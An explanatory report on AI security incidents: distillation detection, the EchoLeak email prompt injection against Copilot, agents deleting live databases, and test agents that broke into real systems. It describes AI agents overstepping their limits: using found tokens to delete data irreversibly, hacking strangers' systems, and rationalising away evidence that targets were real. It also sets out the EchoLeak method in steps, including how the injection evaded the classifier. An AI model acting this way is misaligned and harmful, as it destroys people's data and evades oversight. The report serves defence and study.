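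Linking accounts is the decisive step because copiers decide how many exchanges go through each account. A better classifier, one that got 0.02 nats from each exchange instead of 0.01, could have the same effect as a link and raise the probability that a single account is copying to 99.8%. But if the copiers used ten times as many accounts for the same work, each would send about 67 exchanges, and even the better classifier would leave each at about 0.4%. Linking the accounts would recover all the evidence, however thinly it was spread. With a network of 20,000 accounts, linking can raise the total evidence far more than any likely improvement in the classifier.

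The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around the average of 667. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, each sent at least 3,400 exchanges on average, enough to expose most of them individually in this example. Khilar, citing Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes a later campaign with far fewer per account. A relay, which is a service that passes on its own customers' requests, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 56 per account. If these were typical customer requests, each might add no evidence, in which case combining them wouldn't either.

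### Testing the idea on real conversations

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether a batch of queries can reveal copying when single queries look harmless. Their program turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how much a batch of 1,500 queries as a whole differs from past ordinary traffic. It flagged every batch that came entirely from a copier, 94% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from a copier, and 59% of batches in which 5% did. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches.

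That false-alarm rate would probably be higher on a real chatbot's traffic. Liu and colleagues drew the past traffic and the new ordinary batches from the same collections of queries, but the topics people ask a real chatbot about change from week to week. When Khilar tried the same kind of test on real chatbot conversations, with a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6%.

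Khilar added simulated campaigns to those conversations. In each campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and no account was busier than a typical user. Tests that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. Khilar then looked for groups of accounts whose queries shifted towards the same topics at the same time. When the campaigns used maths training questions, the three main group tests caught them in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. When real users' queries made up half of each campaign, only one of the three tests still worked, with a detection rate of 50 to 96% depending on the set-up.

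The hardest campaigns to catch consisted entirely of real users' queries, with more maths than usual, and all three tests almost always missed them. But in Khilar's experiments, campaigns that evaded every detector gave a student at most 42% of the improvement it got from an easily detected one. This result comes from one small student model and one maths test, so other copiers might lose much less of the improvement by evading detection.

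The group tests also failed a paired-case test. Honest customers sometimes run a standard set of questions through a model to see how good it is. When Khilar simulated a team doing this from ten accounts, the team triggered the alarms as often as the copiers did. The copiers also made up at least 14% of the accounts in each comparison, far more than on a large service. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no test that caught them reliably without too many false alarms.

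The tests were much more useful when other evidence had already linked some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found nearly all the others, though it was also given the campaign's size, which made the task easier. The result suggests that payment or network records can identify the first few accounts and the queries can help find the rest.

### What links the accounts

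A shared bank card is strong evidence that two accounts have the same operator. A shared network address is weaker evidence, since everyone in an office or university may have the same one. Timing is also useful evidence when accounts start, pause and switch models together. The wording of prompts can also link accounts. Khilar reports that Anthropic connected more than 3,500 accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. These accounts had sent over 151 million exchanges in three months.

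Copiers try to remove these traces. The American agencies say that some resellers automatically strip out identifying metadata and that copiers' software switches to another route when a company blocks one. Khilar suggests detecting copiers by this switching. The service would slow a suspected group at random times and check whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82 to 98% of honest teams whose software had a backup account.

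Linking accounts wrongly can hide a copier or cast suspicion on an honest customer. In the earlier example, each of an honest customer's exchanges would count against copying by about 0.01 nats on average. If the service linked a copier's account to an honest account of the same size, the evidence would roughly cancel out, and the estimated probability of copying would return to about 1 in 1,000. If it linked the honest account to five copiers' accounts, the honest customer would look more suspicious.

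This matters because the agencies advise secretly altering the answers that suspected copiers get. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want secrecy so that copiers don't look for a way around the measure. A wrongly suspected business would then pay for worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. A 44% score would be far too low to justify this, because more than half of the accounts with that score would belong to honest customers. An identity check would be a better response to that score, since an honest customer could pass it and carry on.

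Identity checks help because false identities take more effort to get than email addresses. Anthropic has tightened them for education, security research and start-up accounts, the kinds that copiers most often abused. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that middlemen also hijack other people's identities. A check can then confirm that a real person exists without showing who is using the account.

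Companies also need to compare records, because a copier can divide its work among Claude, GPT and Gemini. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI confirmed it shares information about distillation through an industry forum. SecureWorld argues that there is no established mechanism for the wider exchange the agencies want, and that the agencies didn't specify who would run it or what legal protection participants would have. A list of suspicious payment cards and network addresses would be easier to share than customers' conversations and more useful for linking activity across companies.

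### Theft of the weights

Distillation produces an imitation of a model. Copying the model itself requires stealing its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. OWASP's current list puts both kinds of copying under unbounded consumption, but they need very different defences. The weights are stored in files on the company's computers. Customers' requests never touch those files directly, and a thief can copy them without sending the model a single message.

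Liu and colleagues note that researchers have extracted parts of commercial models through their public interfaces. *HE-OFT* (2026) adds that recovering a model's final layer became harder once providers stopped returning the more detailed outputs that made it possible. Restricting what the interface returns works against this attack even if nobody recognises the requests.

A model can also be copied without querying it if its weights leak. The best-known case began in February 2023, when Meta started giving its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model.

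In both cases the company had already handed the files to outsiders, so the important decisions were whom to trust and whether to let the files leave. A company that keeps its weights to itself can limit which employees and programs may read them, record every access and cap how much data can leave its network. A cap is especially useful because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would need almost two days to send at 100 megabits a second. Once a thief has the complete files, they can run the model on their own machines, where the company can't link accounts or monitor messages.

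## An email that made an office assistant leak data

An attacker may need only an email to steal a company's documents if an AI assistant reads the company's mail and can open its files. In 2025 the security research team Aim Labs showed that this worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They named the attack EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. It is a prompt injection, which is text from a user or an outside source that makes a model depart from what its operator or user intended.

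### How EchoLeak worked

Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material, which the model reads along with the question. As the team's head explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the attacker's email could come from any address. It sat in the inbox until the user asked Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover. To make a match likely, the researchers wrote one long email with many sections, each headed as a complete guide to a topic such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the attack instructions in each section.

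In the email, the attacker told the reader to add the most sensitive information available to a web address. Copilot's answer then included an image at that address. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server. The user didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The attacker also told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, citing compliance reasons, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

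Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the report on his blog, had seen the same pattern in a dozen other products. The attack requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. In EchoLeak, the private data was anything in Copilot's context, including the chat so far and any emails or documents it had fetched.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. The public vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), appeared on 11 June and includes Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but no description of how the fix works. Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity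 agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after publication. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Microsoft for this, since a victim would have seen little sign of the theft.

Criminals have since begun trying similar attacks. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and any AI assistant that processes them, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

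### What a classifier could see at each point

| Point in the attack | Text a classifier could read | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A long guide for employees, with strange instructions in it | Some, because the instructions call for the most sensitive information available |
| The user asks a question | An ordinary question about, say, parental leave | None |
| Copilot answers | An answer containing an image address with company data in it | Strong, if the classifier recognises the data |

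Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia says this makes detection inherently difficult, though not impossible, and that developers have too few examples of real attacks to train on.

But this email did contain a signal that a better classifier could probably have caught. It told the assistant to collect secrets from outside the email, an instruction that Ravia calls the core red flag and that few honest outsiders would write. The attacker could then switch to a request like "Include the figures from the latest forecast," which would also steal something valuable but is normal in a business email.

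Copilot's answer was easier to judge than the email, because an assistant rarely has a good reason to put private data in the address of an outside image. An attacker could try to disguise the data by having Copilot encode it, but a fixed rule that removes all outside images would still work.

### Who wrote the instruction, and what they may authorise

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to handle the requests in their inbox. One email says, "Please forward the latest price list to Dana Reid at Northfield before noon." If a colleague in sales wrote it and Dana is a customer, the employee wants the file forwarded. But if an outsider wrote it and Dana works for a competitor, forwarding the file leaks the company's prices. The body of the email is the same in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the body can't tell them apart.

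Giving the classifier the sender's address helps, but an intruder who has taken over the colleague's account writes from the same address. Even if the colleague did send the email, it doesn't include the company's rules on what they can share. A sales manager, for example, may be free to share a price list but not the payroll. And because the colleague was writing to the employee, whether the assistant should act on the email depends on what the employee has delegated to it.

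The assistant's action doesn't distinguish the two cases either. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, monitors did very well by checking whether the agent had obeyed a planted instruction. Here the assistant obeys an instruction in both cases, and it is right to do so in one of them.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) point out in *DriftNet* that forwarding a document can be routine or theft, depending on whether the recipient is one of the user's known contacts, and that the text of the step doesn't show which. Their detector therefore receives the user's contact list as well as the record of the agent's actions. The list is a sensible addition, but it can make a legitimate email to a new customer look like theft, and theft through a colleague's hijacked account look routine.

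### How detectors fare when attacks are rare

Researchers often report excellent scores for detectors of hijacked agents. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. In a real office, successful hijacks are probably a small fraction of sessions.

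The researchers tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. Each detector scored the record of a finished session, so these were trajectory-level controls. One detector combined counts of the tools an agent had used with general features of its behaviour, such as run length. Its AUC was a respectable 0.879. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be correct. If 0.1% were hijacked, about one alert in 250 would be correct.

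The kind of harmless work in the test mattered as much as the attack rate. The same detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs that looked suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be right if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. A finance team that regularly sends urgent payments to new suppliers should expect a figure closer to 3.9%.

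A detector that read the full text, including the planted instructions, scored almost perfectly on AgentDrift. Much of that success came from how a model had generated the data. For instance, the term "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training runs and under 5% of the attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues tested this detector on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, its AUC fell to 0.52. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there.

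#### Unfamiliar tools

When an office connects its assistant to a new payroll system, the detector has to deal with a tool it has never seen. To test this situation, the researchers hid the names of tools from detectors that had learned to use those names. The table shows the two extremes.

| What the detector uses | AUC, all tools familiar | AUC, none familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
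|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| The same, trained with some tool names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5 to 7% | 5 to 7% |

The best ordinary detector became the worst, and the tool-based detectors had lost their advantage by the time about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. The main cause was that the sequence detector had a code for "unknown tool", but no training run contained one, so its response to that code was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names during training is easy to do and fixed most of the problem.

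Attackers can also change what a detector measures. The behavioural features included the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can easily increase by padding an email. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the share of hijacks that the sequence detector caught fell from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the padded instructions would still fool an agent.

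#### Asking whether an action serves the user

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was the only detector that worked on both benchmarks. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the planted text, to check whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. Its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either of two underlying models, but this may overstate its performance because Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

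This question is much closer to the real issue, which is whose instruction the agent is following. But at a 2% attack rate, fewer than 10% of the monitor's alerts would be correct with an open Llama model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. The monitor would also struggle with the request about Dana, because an employee who tells an assistant to deal with the inbox has authorised it to act on emails in general.

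Abbasi and colleagues study audits of finished sessions. A company can use such an audit to learn what it has lost, but the audit would come too late to stop EchoLeak, which needed only one answer to send the data out. The data also leaked through an image in the answer, so a detector that checked only tool calls might have found just an ordinary search.

### Keeping track of where text came from

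The mail server detects whether an email came from outside the company. A system can attach this information to the text as a label, but the label must be outside the email's body, since anyone can type "from the IT department" there. Ravia argues that an email from outside should have few privileges, and that using one to retrieve internal data breaks the old security rule of giving each program only the access it needs.

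A label that the model only reads may not be enough. Pinjari and Saint-Germain write that a language model "draws no hard line between data and instructions", so it might still follow instructions in a persuasive email. Something other than the model has to enforce the difference.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed a system called CaMeL to do this. Suppose the employee writes, "Send Dana the file she asked for in her last email." CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

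1. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program. The program finds Dana's last email, extracts the name of the file, fetches the file and sends it to Dana's address in the contact list.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the file name. It can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks each tool call against a written policy.

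If the email also contains an instruction to send the payroll to a stranger, the assistant won't follow it, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one. But Dana's email could still name the payroll file instead of the price list. The plan would then fetch the payroll, and only the policy would stop the assistant from sending it.

This protection makes the assistant less useful. A task like "Deal with the requests in my inbox" is difficult to plan in advance because the steps depend on emails that the planning model isn't allowed to read. Somebody also has to write the policies, and loose ones will let the payroll leak. Under strict policies, the assistant will keep asking for approval, and an employee who sees fifty such questions a day will soon approve them without reading. A planted email can also still contain a lie, which the assistant may repeat in a summary.

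### Closing the ways out

A company can also prevent such an attack by removing one of Willison's three conditions. Keeping outside email away from the assistant would have stopped EchoLeak, but it could then no longer summarise a customer's complaint. Keeping private files away from the assistant would remove most of the reason for having one. Blocking the ways data can leave is usually less disruptive. Users lose outside images and clickable links in answers, which is annoying but tolerable.

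Microsoft already had two sensible controls against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser would load images only from about 30 approved groups of web addresses. Ravia's team found another way of writing links that the first control missed. They then found a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that would fetch any address it received, including the attacker's, so that one service was enough to bypass the list.

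In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed a related Copilot flaw called SearchLeak, which required one click, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes it as fully mitigated. On 3 December the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks that started with an unread email, together called ReLeak. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. They still complained that "too little progress has been made", as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft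 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

Blocking outgoing data limits theft, but an assistant that can edit or delete files can do serious damage without sending anything anywhere.

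## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a program in which AI models write and run code, and it was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no attacker had planted an instruction.

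Later reports disagree about the details. For example, Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service. Two sources were much closer to the events. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about a day after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab then gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both describe a Railway token and print the command the agent sent.

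### What happened

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs that send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data.

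The agent sent Railway one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

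More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. The recovered data probably came from those.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not describe what caused the action, though the mistake is plausible. The agent also quoted one of its rules, which banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a call to Railway.

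### Three causes of excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output do damage, regardless of why the model went wrong. An honest mistake and a planted email can therefore require the same fix. The entry lists the usual causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and PocketOS had all three. According to ReversingLabs, the entry rose to third place in the 2026 list.

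An agent has too much functionality when its tools can do things the job doesn't require. PocketOS's agent could run terminal commands, so it could send any request to any service on the internet. OWASP recommends narrow tools, such as one that can only write a file. That is good advice for an assistant that summarises email, but it is hard to follow for a coding agent, which needs a terminal to run tests and install software. Protections on an agent's other tools may not cover the terminal, either. A reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, explained that Cursor's protection for files outside a project limits its editing tools but not terminal commands.

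Permissions are what other systems allow the agent to do. Crane says that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but he concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A project token might not have helped PocketOS anyway, because Abdelwahab describes these tokens as limited by project and environment, not by type of action. If the domains belonged to the live site, a token for managing them would have needed access to the live environment, and might still have been able to delete its data.

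The agent also had too much autonomy, because it could carry out an irreversible action without a person's approval. The only safeguard was the written rules. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing", and argues that the token system and the service that performs the deletion have to do the enforcing.

### What the deletion call contained

The command consisted of the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, a string of letters and numbers. It didn't include the word "production" or the company's name. As with the Friday delete command in the first section, an engineer clearing a test volume would send the same command, though here the ID would differ. A classifier would need a list of volumes to recognise a live one, and even then it couldn't tell whether the deletion was a mistake, since companies sometimes delete a live volume on purpose after moving the data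 elsewhere.

A per-message classifier could still have recognised that the command would delete something and held it for approval, giving Crane a chance to stop it. Whether this works in practice depends on how many other commands the classifier would hold and how carefully people would read them.

### What approval costs

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 deletion commands a week, mostly on temporary files, old branches and test databases. One in 10,000 would destroy live data, or about five a year. If the classifier holds every deletion for approval and someone spends ten seconds on each, approvals take just under three hours a week. But ten seconds is rarely enough to find out which system a command will reach. Checking properly might take two minutes per command, or about 33 hours a week, nearly a full-time job.

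Now suppose the classifier also has a list of which systems are live, and only ten of the 1,000 commands affect them. Checking those ten properly takes 20 minutes a week. Approval becomes practical mainly because the classifier uses information that isn't in the commands.

Careful checking is also hard to keep up. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.99% of them. An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or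 more prompts. At 5%, the company in the example would catch one of its harmful deletions about every four years.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so owners of a live database would probably do better. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

#### Letting a classifier approve commands

Anthropic ran the same experiment to compare people's decisions with those of "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether Claude Code may run a command. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous commands.

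Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask for approval.

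This classifier is meant to catch dangers that closely match the PocketOS case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists agents that use a credential they happened to find, and agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The classifier is designed to block that search. Blocking a similar search at PocketOS could have stopped the agent before it had the means to delete the volume.

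But it reads the user's messages as well as the agent's tool calls, so it isn't a per-message classifier. Anthropic also tested a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, because a tool call doesn't show what the user wanted. In the PocketOS case, the user's messages would have been useful evidence, since nobody had asked for a deletion. They would have helped much less if an engineer had asked the agent to delete the staging volume and it had picked the wrong one.

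The full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. These errors do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

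### Controls that would have stopped the deletion

Environment-level controls could have prevented this loss even if nobody had recognised the command as dangerous. The table lists one for each step of the incident, from the token to the backups.

| Step | Control that would have broken the chain | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | Keep live credentials out of files the agent can read | Some tasks need a live credential |
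| The agent contacts Railway from its terminal | A sandbox that blocks the connection | An agent that publishes software needs the connection |
| The token works on the live system | Separate accounts for test and live systems | Someone copies a live token into the test files |
| The token allows deletions | A token that can change domains and nothing else | The agent could still take the website offline |
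| Railway deletes the volume immediately | A delay, during which the owner can undo the deletion | Nobody notices in time |
| The backups disappear with the volume | Backups stored elsewhere, under credentials the agent can't use | Changes made since the last backup are lost |

The first four controls apply the principle of least privilege, the minimal-access rule that EchoLeak broke. Their main drawback is that somebody has to work out in advance what access the task needs. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious because each new capability requires more configuration. People in a hurry grant too much access, and the excess stays in place. PocketOS's token was probably convenient for managing domains, and it caused no trouble until an agent found it.

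In ReversingLabs' article on the 2026 OWASP list, the software executive Larry Maccherone objects to restricting agents, arguing that less agency makes a system less able to find and repair its own faults. He also expects security teams to respond to every risk by adding another approval step. The evidence on approval prompts supports his second point. His first is weaker here, because a coding agent doesn't need the power to delete a live database to repair a test copy.

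The last two controls make mistakes recoverable without restricting what the agent can do. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have saved the database. Railway already had a 48-hour delay, but it applied only to deletions made in the website's dashboard. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee told them in a help forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

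A delay works well for a live database, because customers complain as soon as the database disappears, but less well for old tax records that nobody will open until next year. The company can recover those records from backups if it keeps the backups long enough. With a nightly backup in a separate place, Crane could have restored everything except the changes made since the last backup, without Railway's help.

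Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. A text message to the owner's phone would work, but asking for the volume's name wouldn't, since an agent can type it. Such messages should be rare enough that people keep reading them.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which has short-lived tokens and limits agents to a fixed set of actions. An agent can still use a permitted action on the wrong target, so he goes too far when he writes that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

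### Two other deletions

Another company had lost a database this way before PocketOS did. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) cites this incident as one of several such cases. Removing the agent's write access during the freeze would have protected the data even if the agent ignored the instruction not to make changes.

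A deletion on 28 July 2026 would have been harder for a classifier to recognise. A developer had given an agent running Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a temporary "shadow" database, which Prisma wipes at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Prisma then deleted all 22 tables.

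Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the losses included user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries describing software tools. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The command PocketOS's agent sent had "delete" in its name, but this one was for planning a change, and its only sign of danger was an address in the wrong field. A classifier that looked for deletion commands would not have flagged it. Detecting the danger would have required knowing how Prisma treats a shadow database and that the address belonged to the live database.

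Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames such accidents on tools more than on agents. When a warning stops an automated command, the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Prisma's new version has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database, which removes two ways of losing data. But Madden admits that an agent with the password to a live database can still connect directly and run any command.

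The Prisma agent was deliberately given access, while PocketOS's agent found its token by searching. Both could destroy live data without a person's approval, and both apparently mistook a live system for a disposable one. The same mistake can harm strangers when an agent's task is to break into computers.

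## Test agents that broke into real systems

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know what safeguards each model needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Running the same commands against a real company would be a crime, but they harm nobody on a closed test network. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had got out of such tests and broken into real systems.

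### Four tests with an open connection

On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all in tests by an outside partner, Irregular. It found a fourth in August. Anthropic published the fullest account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September 2026. In all four incidents, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

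- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same test attacked the same company.
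- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the flag elsewhere and broke into neighbouring machines that belonged to strangers, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a stranger's system.

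In a properly closed test, the models could have sent the same commands without harming anyone. Whether the commands did harm depended on the network, as it did when PocketOS's agent deleted a live database. But PocketOS's command left out which system it would reach, whereas the prompts in these tests misstated it. Using the prompt to interpret each command would have made a classifier more confident, wrongly, that the command was harmless.

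Anthropic's ordinary hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic tested them on. They flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each run, including many from before the model reached the internet. They also triggered on the instructions alone, because the instructions described an attack. Companies turn these classifiers off for such tests because they detect the hacking that the test calls for, and would stop a test that was properly closed off from the internet just as quickly.

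### Evidence that the models explained away

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, which seemed to think their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that this had been too generous, because the models had seen plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet and had tended to explain it away. For example, when Mythos 5 met the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

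Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier messages. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly stated that a system was real at only about 1% of steps. Reading each result alone worked far better than reading it with the earlier messages, which included the false statement about internet access and the model's own repeated conclusion that nothing was real.

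The gap is probably smaller than the difference between the two figures, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. The 79% also doesn't measure how often the copies would call a good simulation real. If they did so nearly as often, their answers would be little help in telling an open network from a closed one. Some of the evidence was ambiguous too. The research model tested its surroundings for a long time and found genuine security certificates but also implausibly fast replies.

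Someone reading a whole run could still have found evidence. Anthropic tested whether two of its existing monitors would have found it. One was Claude Code's auto mode, and the other checks records afterward, mainly for sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the later monitor flagged | The same, with the model's reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% | About 50% |
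| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of those in the attack | Not reported |
| Research model | 7% | Some, probably only because the model wrote about the harm | None |

The later monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Removing the reasoning recovered much of the missed signal. Extra text can easily make a real monitor worse, although the bound in the first section implies that it can't hurt the best possible monitor, which could ignore it.

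The research model's run is closer to having no signal. Its commands and their results looked like an ordinary exercise, and Anthropic suggests the record may not have shown that anyone had been harmed.

#### Telling the model the truth

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with different information. When Anthropic added a line to a tool result saying the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan to upload the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Vaguer hints made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but didn't clearly change what it did.

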